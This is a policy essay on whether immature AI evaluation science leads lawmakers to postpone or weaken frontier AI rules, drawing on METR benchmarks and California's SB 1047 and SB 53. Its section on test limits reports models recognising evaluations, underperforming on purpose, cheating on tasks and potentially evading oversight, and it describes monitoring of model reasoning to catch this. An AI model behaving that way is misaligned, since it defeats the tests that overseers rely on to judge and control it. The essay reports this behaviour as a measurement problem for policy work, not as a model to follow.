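# Does weak AI evaluation science lead legislators to postpone or weaken regulation?

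## What the question means and how it can be tested

Legislators in the European Union, California, Brazil, South Korea and elsewhere have been writing laws for artificial intelligence (AI) over the past few years. Many of these laws and bills single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Much of what the drafters want depends on someone being able to test such a model and judge how dangerous it is, with enough confidence to justify a fine or a refusal to approve the model. The science behind such tests is young and has well-known weaknesses.

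The question is whether weak evaluation science causes legislators to postpone or weaken AI rules, or mostly gives them a respectable reason for decisions they make on other grounds. If it is the cause, spending money on better tests should lead to earlier or stronger rules. Otherwise, legislators will stall the same rules for some other reason even after the tests improve.

### What a law needs from an evaluation

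An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or might cause. Evaluations include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour by attacking a model, and trials with human users. Researchers can learn something from a rough test, but a legislator who wants to base a legal duty on a test needs five things from it.

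Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, split it into three parts. Construct validity is whether the test captures the property in its name. Internal validity is whether the study supports its conclusion in the setting where it took place. External validity is whether that conclusion carries over to the people and places where the system will be used. They give the example of an employer who uses a system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job, and who rejects an applicant with a low forecast for lacking diligence. The forecast may be accurate, but the employer has not measured diligence. They contrast this with software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, where the disease has a clinical definition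 and leaves visible signs. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon looks closer to the hiring example. The model may answer virology exam questions very well, but showing that its answers would get a novice through the laboratory work requires separate evidence.

The test must also be reliable, meaning that it gives repeatable results. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, distinguishes reliability from validity because a test can return the same wrong answer every time. Even repeatability is hard to achieve with generative AI because, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, the same input can lead to different outputs.

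A law that treats two firms equally also needs scores that mean the same thing for both. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a journalist who described the field as "a tangle of sloppy tests [and] apples-to-oranges comparisons".

A score also needs a link to harm. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most relevant to losing control of a system. Where the link is missing, drafters use a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the harm in the rule. The usual one is a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that compute can be a poor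 proxy for risk, but think it may be the only tenable one until government agencies can evaluate models well.

Finally, somebody qualified has to run the test. That could be a private auditor or an AI safety institute, which is a government body that tests advanced models and develops testing methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that private assurance work on AI was fragmented and largely ad hoc.

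### Four ways to avoid a hard rule

A legislature that finds a rule too difficult has several ways out, and the word "delay" blurs them.

- Declining to legislate means deciding that no rule is needed. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser whom Casper and colleagues quote, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem", and a legislature that agreed with him would decline.
- Deferral means postponing a rule, by not passing it yet or by setting or moving a later start date. In July 2025 a committee amendment to SB 53, a California bill on frontier models, added yearly outside audits that would begin only in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill.
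- Dilution means passing a rule after removing or softening its demanding parts. SB 1047, the predecessor that California's governor vetoed, would have made developers able to shut a model down completely; the amended SB 53 would only have made them disclose whether they could.
- Delegation means passing a rule and leaving its technical content to an agency, standards body or commission. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) observes, hardly specifies what that involves.

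These categories can overlap. A refusal "until the science is ready" counts as a deferral even if nobody names a date, but a refusal on the merits does not. Delegation can become deferral if the body given the task does not finish it, which is roughly how the EU came to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Those rules rely on European technical standards called harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited these standards, firms that follow them are presumed to comply with the rules.

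### Which duties depend on measurement

Measurement-dependent rules are legal duties that cannot operate without an agreed test, standard or qualified assessor. Other rules work tolerably well without these, for reasons regulation scholars have long understood. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, performance-based rules set results that the firm must reach or avoid, and management-based rules require the firm to analyse its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based rules can be effective when firms differ a great deal and regulators find results hard to monitor.

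In one of their cases, meat inspection, American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which rarely detects microbes. This gap in measurement led to a different kind of rule. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required processors to identify the points in production where they could eliminate or reduce a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, carry the argument over to AI. A car's AI-assisted brakes can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes, because everyone knows what brakes are for. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a uniform performance test to fit. Applied to the duties that appear in AI bills, the reasoning gives roughly this order:

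| Duty | What someone must be able to establish | Dependence on measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limit | How dangerous the model is, before release | Heavy |
| Conformity check | Whether the system meets each requirement of a standard | Heavy |
| Third-party audit | Whether the developer meets a law, a standard or its own commitments | Heavy, though lighter for checks against the firm's own plan |
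| Process duty | Whether the firm has a plan and follows it | Light |
| Disclosure | Whether the firm published the document, and truthfully | Light |
| Incident report | Whether a listed event happened | Light |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether the employer retaliated | Light |
| Liability | What harm occurred and what caused it | Light to middling |
| Outright ban | Whether the system falls under the definition | Light |

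The AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate shows what "heavy" means in practice. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) divides compliance into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the pass mark. The requirement's wording doesn't settle any of these. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who think compliance with the Act will be difficult or impossible to measure, because no agreed benchmarks exist for basic ideas such as bias.

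The sorting concerns whether a rule can be applied, not whether it achieves its purpose, so a "light" rule may do little good. A developer can fully comply with a duty to publish its test results by publishing the results of bad tests. Similarly, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems, which looks simple but will not end discrimination if a model can learn it from postal codes.

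Doubts about the science behind an AI system can also be an argument for banning it. The AI Act prohibits most use of AI to infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, and Mukundan and colleagues note that one of its recitals points to the scientific limitations of such systems.

Liability rules are the hardest to sort. Suppose a statute makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes unless the developer tested the model "reasonably" before release. The rule contains no number, but a judge has to decide what counts as reasonable testing, and seems to need the missing evaluation science to do so. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that courts apply such open-textured duties, whose content the statute leaves to later judgment, by comparing a person's conduct with what they would expect of other people. The paper raises the concern that judges cannot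 make this comparison for decisions that an AI system takes, and that most human activities have no agreed performance metric to use instead.

But testing a model before release is an action, and a judge can ask whether the developer ran the same tests as its competitors. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to make this comparison using the firms' own safety documents. Courts can therefore apply liability for unreasonable testing even without a valid test. However, the rule misses bad testing that is common to the whole industry, because if every developer relies on the same uninformative benchmark, each of them looks reasonable. Developers also cannot know in advance what will satisfy the court. Liability for unreasonable testing therefore sits in the middle of the table. A ban on releasing any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" sounds similar but belongs at the top, because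 no harm has yet occurred for a judge to examine and the decision depends entirely on a forecast.

### The causal argument

The claim that weak evaluation science holds back AI law needs three premises.

1. AI evaluation cannot yet support the rules that legislators want.
2. Legislators treat this as a reason to defer or dilute those rules.
3. This reason, and not another, changes the outcome.

The premise that AI evaluation science is weak has broad support. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that governments with otherwise very different approaches to regulation increasingly agree that the gap exists. Whether the science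 is too weak still depends on the particular rule, because tests too weak to support a release limit may be good enough for a duty to publish test results.

In at least some cases, it is also easy to document that legislators treat the gap as a reason to postpone or weaken regulation. The California committee wrote that it was giving a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. But such a statement cannot establish that the audits would have started earlier if the auditors had existed.

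Most of the dispute is about this last step, a claim about what would have happened if the tests had been better. If opposition from developers would have blocked a clause anyway, better tests would not have saved it, even if a legislator's complaints about them were sincere. Casper and colleagues suspect that calls for more evidence are often a pretext. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries funded doubt and then cited it. This history makes pretext a serious possibility for AI, but it cannot show which deferrals are pretexts.

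### Rival explanations

Four other causes could produce the same postponed and weakened laws.

Industry opposition is the most obvious other reason legislators might postpone or weaken regulation. It can be subtler than crude pressure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, refers to earlier work on "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. An immature science of testing makes this easier.

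Economic competition is a separate motive, since a legislator may fear losing an industry without hearing from a lobbyist. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, appealed to this fear when it warned that SB 53 could push AI development out of California or abroad.

A third cause is conflict between levels of government. A state may postpone or weaken regulation because it expects the federal government to act or object, and the quality of the tests then has little effect on the decision.

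Of the other reasons to postpone or weaken regulation, doubt about the risk itself is the hardest to separate from weak evaluation science. Being unable to measure how dangerous models are is different from not believing they are dangerous, but people slide from one to the other, and weak tests add to the doubt because they help keep the risk uncertain. One workable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a better test would change the doubter's mind. A legislator who would accept a convincing trial of what novices can do with a model's help doubts the measurement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, object more deeply, at least to estimates of the risk from human-level AI, because they hold that no past data exist against which to calibrate such a probability. A better benchmark would not supply those data. The same uncertainty underlies the evidence dilemma,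 the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to read the reasons politicians gave in veto messages, committee reports, recitals and letters. Politicians choose reasons that will look good in public, so a stated reason is stronger evidence when the speaker wanted the rule and compromised reluctantly, and when the speaker names a specific missing test or assessor. A general claim that the science isn't ready is weak evidence when it comes from an opponent of the whole bill.

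A better test is to compare which clauses of a single bill survive. If measurement is the obstacle, release limits and audits should be cut first and whistleblower protection should stay, as the table above suggests. Casper and colleagues argue that legislators ought to behave this way. Limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, but it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing evidence. However, process rules are usually also cheaper for industry, so a bill reduced to disclosure is consistent with both explanations.

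Comparing legislatures can help test whether weak evaluation science leads lawmakers to postpone or weaken regulation. Evaluation research is available across borders, so lawmakers in Sacramento, Brussels and Seoul can draw on much the same tests. If one legislature enacts a rule that depends on measurement and another drops a similar rule, the state of the science cannot by itself explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because legislatures differ in many other ways and copy each other.

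The last test is whether a postponed rule takes effect once the gap in evaluation science narrows. A rule postponed for lack of auditors should take effect when auditors exist. If legislators postpone it again for a different reason, the lack of auditors probably wasn't the real cause of the first delay. This is potentially the strongest of the four tests, but it is also the slowest, and the models keep changing while evaluations improve.

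### An invented bill

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill on frontier models with these five clauses:

1. No developer may release a model that scores above a fixed level on a test of help with biological weapons.
2. An outside auditor checks each developer every year.
3. A developer whose model passes a state-approved safety test is immune from negligence suits.
4. Developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.
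5. A developer pays for any catastrophic harm that its model causes, however carefully it tested.

Clauses 3 and 5 are there to pull the explanations apart. Immunity needs a trustworthy test as much as the release limit does, but developers would welcome it. Strict liability needs no test of the model before release, and developers would fight it. (A clause about "reasonable" testing would have muddied the comparison.)

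| Clause | Needs good measurement | Developers oppose it | If the measurement gap decides | If industry pressure decides | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release limit | Yes | Strongly | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| 2. Outside audit | Yes | Somewhat | Waits for auditors | Falls or becomes voluntary | Waits or falls |
| 3. Immunity for passing a test | Yes | No | Falls or waits | Survives | Survives |
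| 4. Publication and incident reports | Little | Mildly | Survives | Survives, perhaps trimmed | Survives |
| 5. Strict liability | Little | Strongly | Survives | Falls | Survives |

The immunity and liability clauses provide most of the evidence for choosing between the explanations. The loss of the release limit is likely to attract the most attention, but it doesn't help with that choice, and neither does the survival of the publication clause. The last column describes a mixed account that seems at least as plausible as the pure ones. In this account, developers choose which clauses to attack, but they succeed only where the missing science gives undecided legislators a reason to agree. If so, better tests would save the release limit, even though industry began the opposition to it.

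The other rival explanations are harder to detect in the evidence. Conflict with a national government should put the whole bill at risk, including its publication requirements. Legislators who fear losing business should postpone or weaken the clauses that neighbouring jurisdictions lack. A legislator who doubts the risk should not object much to strict liability, since developers would owe nothing for a catastrophe unless it happened.

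Sponsors of real bills trade one clause for another, so a sponsor may drop a liability clause to win votes for disclosure rather than because anyone defeated it on its merits. A veto removes every clause at once and leaves nothing to compare, unless the sponsor introduces a second bill.

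## Why AI evaluations do not yet support firm legal thresholds

The release limit in the invented bill needs a better test than any other clause, because one number decides whether a company may sell its product. According to Weidinger and colleagues, before a field can produce numbers reliable enough for this, it needs theories that make testable predictions, instruments that give consistent results and generalise beyond the laboratory, and time to keep correcting those instruments. They give the example of early thermometers, which disagreed until engineers found a reliable liquid, and whose calibration led to a deeper understanding of temperature. AI researchers have more often built a fixed benchmark, expected it to lose its value within months, and then built another. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that for many questions about real-world performance and safety, "there are simply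 no valid, reliable evaluations available yet".

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

The best evidence on construct validity comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The 445 came from a pool of 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A group of 29 experts reviewed them, answering the same 21 questions about each.

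Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", an obvious candidate for a safety law, is one of the contested concepts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. In the other 84%, readers cannot tell whether one model's two-point lead over another is real.

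Bean and colleagues also explain how a sensible-looking test can mislead. A benchmark might reuse questions from the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well may still fail on larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also covers published academic benchmarks up to 2024, whereas the tests that matter most for a release limit are often private ones that developers and governments use to check for dangerous capabilities. Those private tests may be better, but outsiders find that hard to check.

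Researchers have ways to check what a benchmark measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two that psychologists have used since the 1950s. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). A set of benchmarks that passes both checks probably measures some shared ability, but the checks don't establish whether that ability is dangerous.

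### From test results to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in writing the report, under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is about as close to an official consensus as the field has, so a legislator who mentions the gap has a real basis for doing so.

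Programming offers the clearest examples, because people can see what happens to the code afterwards. SWE-bench is an automatically graded benchmark of software repairs. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the research nonprofit METR found that many code changes that pass the benchmark would not be good enough to merge into the actual project. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on METR's own tests, AI agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when their work is judged holistically instead of checked automatically.

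METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios should be given little weight, because Naam derived the longer horizons from a different index of model ability and the companies' staff give their models a different mix of jobs. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself found its models do less well on its employees' real tasks than on METR's easier, checkable ones.

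Benchmarks could overstate or understate the dangers that safety laws address. A benchmark that overstates a model's usefulness at work might understate how much the model can help a determined person with some training and good tools. Misuse depends on what people do with a model's answers, which testers have seldom studied. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how humans interact with the system.

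### When the model recognises the test

Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to the safety report's press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This casts doubt on evaluators' assumption that a model's behaviour during a test is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

When a model can recognise that it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on what the test measures. In tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users, a good result may only show how the model behaves when it recognises a test. In tests of ability, a low score may mean that the model held back. High scores on ability tests are harder to fake, although a model can cheat. Repeating a test is unlikely to expose the problem, because a model that recognises the test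 once will probably recognise it again and produce consistent results.

Evaluators have partial remedies. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Both steps relied on OpenAI's cooperation, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

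### Scores that move while the model stays the same

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected some of the old ones and changed its testing software. It then measured 14 existing models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, an increase of 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that METR had reported its uncertainty fairly, but also that the uncertainty was large. Even with the larger set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes and a 95% interval from 170 to 729. A legal threshold of six hours would fall inside that interval, so a legislature could not have determined from this estimate whether the model was above or below it.

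Part of the uncertainty comes from how long the tasks take humans. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's chart with the uncertainty in human times included. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters less to forecasters, who mostly care about the trend, than to legislators setting a limit on the horizon itself.

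The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how human time relates to difficulty for AI, and found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this defect, so scores can roughly rank models but not show how much better one is than another. This matters less when applying a release limit, which only sorts models into those above and those below, than when legislators choose where to set the limit or try to make it twice as strict.

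### A 50% limit, worked through

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that scores above 50% on a test of 100 independent tasks, and a model scores exactly 50%. The 100 tasks are a sample of those the evaluators could have set, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 40% to 60%, so the regulator cannot tell from this test whether the model's true success rate is above or below 50%.

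| Independent tasks | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49% to 51% |

Whether a model is legal can then depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model is below the threshold, the model must score about 40% or lower on the 100-task test. If the regulator must show that the model is above the threshold, the model must score about 60% or higher. A model that scores between those figures is legal if the burden falls on the regulator and illegal if it falls on the developer. With 1,000 tasks, this range narrows to between about 47% and 53%.

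A short test is also easier to pass through repeated attempts. A model whose true success rate is 55% should fail, but on a 100-task test it will score 50% or less, and so pass, about 18% of the time. If the developer can take five fresh versions of the test and submit the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to roughly 64%. On a 1,000-task test, the chance of passing in a single attempt is less than one in a thousand.

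Adding more tasks helps a good deal, as long as they are independent. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so running the same tasks again mostly produces the same results. For the same reason, a test of 1,000 questions made by wording 100 problems in ten different ways may carry little more information than the original 100.

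Adding tasks does not improve a test's validity. Suppose the test demands an awkward answer format that lowers the model's score by eight points, and a fairer test would have shown a success rate of 58%. (Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a specific output format, which can be difficult for a model.) The interval from the 100-task test, 40% to 60%, includes the correct rate, but the interval from the 1,000-task test, 47% to 53%, excludes it. Using ten times as many tasks has made the regulator confident of a false result. The same would happen if the model deliberately underperformed by eight points, or if the exam questions did not reflect laboratory skill.

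### Models that outgrow the test

METR's researchers estimate a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task, then finding the length at which that chance is 50%. They need some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails; otherwise the estimate is guesswork. But they have been running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

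METR responded with a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, the leading models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year. If a legislature wrote a particular test into a bill, the leading models could easily master it before the law took effect.

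Replacement benchmarks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in METR's new task set are estimates.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that need judgment and have no answer key. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, so AI is not yet relieving the shortage of good tests. Models are improving at this too. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the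 bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But those ratings rest on staff opinion and a small number of tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A "borderline" rating from the people who wrote the task is reasonable research evidence, but it would probably not hold up in a well-funded appeal against a fine.

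### No test, no standard, no assessor

People who say that the science isn't ready may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

People who say that AI evaluations cannot yet support firm legal thresholds may mean that no valid test exists. There is probably no valid test for whether a model would evade human oversight in real use, since a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. Only research can help, and nobody can promise when it will produce a valid test.

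Or they may mean that tests exist but nobody has agreed which one counts. A law that limited models by time horizon would have to specify which estimate to use, because METR has published both 138 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Some jurisdictions are making progress on testing and evaluation standards, but Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* finds no consistent international baseline. A standards body can settle this sort of disagreement by choosing a benchmark, but if it chose a poor one, every developer would be held to the same meaningless number.

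The third possibility is that nobody suitable is available to run the test. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation and says it cannot cover every release. At one point in 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement.

Independence is harder to secure than staff. METR discloses that AI companies whose models it has assessed have given it access to those models and let it use them for free. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators much internal evidence but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and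 disclose where important evidence was missing. Readers who have only the published report, including any regulator, have to largely trust that the evidence supports those conclusions.

A legislature can do a lot about this last problem. It can pay for training, give assessors a legal right to see a company's records and show them to a regulator in confidence, and order an agency to pick a standard. It cannot, however, create a valid test by passing a law. A legislator who postpones a rule because there are too few qualified auditors is therefore citing a shortage that the legislature could reduce, and it is misleading to describe that shortage as "the science isn't ready."

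### What evaluations can already show

Evaluators are in a much stronger position when they want to show that a model *can* do something, because one genuine success is enough. If an agent breaks into a well-defended test network without help, it hardly matters whether the network was representative or whether the agent would succeed 40% or 60% of the time. Evaluators still have to check that the success was genuine. METR uses automated searches to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people then review them.

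A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the model may have had a bad prompt, poor tools or too small a budget, or it may have held back. When METR ran five models on identical tasks in two different software set-ups, two of them scored significantly higher in the older one. A criminal with a better set-up than the evaluators had might likewise get a model to do something it failed to do in testing. The International AI Safety Report describes how several developers faced this problem in 2025, when their tests "could not rule out the possibility" that new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (quoted in Machine Herald, 2026, an AI-written news site). The developers treated the lack of proof as a reason for caution and released the models with stronger safeguards. They did not need a precise score to do this.

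Evaluators can sometimes show convincingly that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model fails at simple steps that a dangerous task requires, even after evaluators have tried hard to help it succeed, it almost certainly cannot do the whole task. This argument worked for weaker models, but it stops working as models start to pass the hardest tests anyone has built. Lewis and ErnestScribbler both accept that rankings and trends have been more reliable.

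Whether current tests are good enough for law therefore depends heavily on how drafters phrase the duty. Today's evaluations can support a rule that a developer must add safeguards once somebody has demonstrated a specified capability, but not a rule that a developer must prove the capability absent before releasing one of the strongest frontier models. The fixed score in the invented bill would work for models far from the threshold but fail for those near it, which are the ones developers and regulators would dispute.

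The rule based on demonstration also has a weakness, because a developer that tests half-heartedly will not find the capability and so will have no obligations under the rule. The law would have to state how hard evaluators must try to bring out a capability before they report that they did not find it, and there is no agreed standard for that either.

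## How the lack of tests and auditors shaped California's frontier AI bills

Since 2024 California's legislature has considered at least ten bills that would have required outside audits of AI or regulated the people who carry them out. The published committee analyses of these bills often list what changed and who objected. This record is a good test of the causal argument's second premise, that legislators treat weak evaluation as a reason to defer or dilute rules. It also bears on the third premise, because the governor vetoed the first frontier bill and the senator who wrote it, Scott Wiener, then introduced another.

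### SB 1047 and the missing standards

Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, in February 2024. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began and to keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these requirements.

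The bill's ban on release and its audit depended heavily on measurement, but the protocol and the shutdown duty did not. The bill set no pass mark and instead referred developers to industry best practice and to guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Wiener that AI safety science was "still in its infancy". She wanted the bill set aside for study and objected, among other things, that the standards it relied on did not yet exist. Wiener (2024) replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that she had misunderstood how the bill used such guidance. NIST had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and the largest developers had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they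 would test for catastrophic capabilities. Because the bill referred to outside guidance instead of fixing its content, the duties could change as the field did. He added that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

Lofgren and Wiener were partly arguing about different gaps. A NIST draft shows that someone is writing down good practice, but not that a developer who follows it can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Lofgren was right in 2024 that developers lacked this ability, and she would still be largely right about the strongest models. Wiener was right that most of the bill could work anyway, because most of its duties concerned what a developer did. The release ban was the exception, and his reply hardly addresses it.

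Lofgren's letter is weaker evidence of cause than its wording suggests, because she opposed the bill as a whole and had several other reasons. She thought it addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting deepfakes and discrimination, and she expected it to drive companies out of California. These objections fit two of the rival explanations, doubt about the risk and economic competition. The legislature also did not take her advice, and passed SB 1047 with the release ban still in it.

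### What the governor asked for

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He mentioned guidance the US AI Safety Institute was then developing. He also described the technology as "still in its infancy", the phrase Lofgren used about the science of testing it.

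Newsom's message does not define "empirical trajectory analysis", which is not a standard term. It presumably means a data-based account of how fast capabilities and risks are growing, something like METR's time-horizon charts. This would not quite have supplied what the bill's hardest clause lacked, because a legislature could have an excellent analysis of that kind and still be unable to say whether a particular model is safe to release.

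The governor also objected that SB 1047 picked out models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". The alternative he described was to evaluate a system's actual risks whatever its size. Drafters use size largely because nobody can measure those risks reliably, so the weak science counted indirectly against the bill by pushing its drafters towards the crude threshold he criticised. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. A better test of the model would not have resolved that complaint, because it concerns what customers do with the model.

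Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He thus accepted the kind of threshold he had criticised in 2024. The best defence of his consistency is that a poor threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish documents than when it triggers a ban on release. That seems fair, but it also suggests that the severity of the duties was a major reason for the veto.

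In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd". He also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text. Wiener had just lost, so his complaints call for some caution, but the second matters here because a governor whose only objection was missing science could have asked for the release ban to start later, or to start when NIST finished its guidance. In the same press release, one of the bill's sponsors blamed the technology industry's influence but offered no evidence about how Newsom decided.

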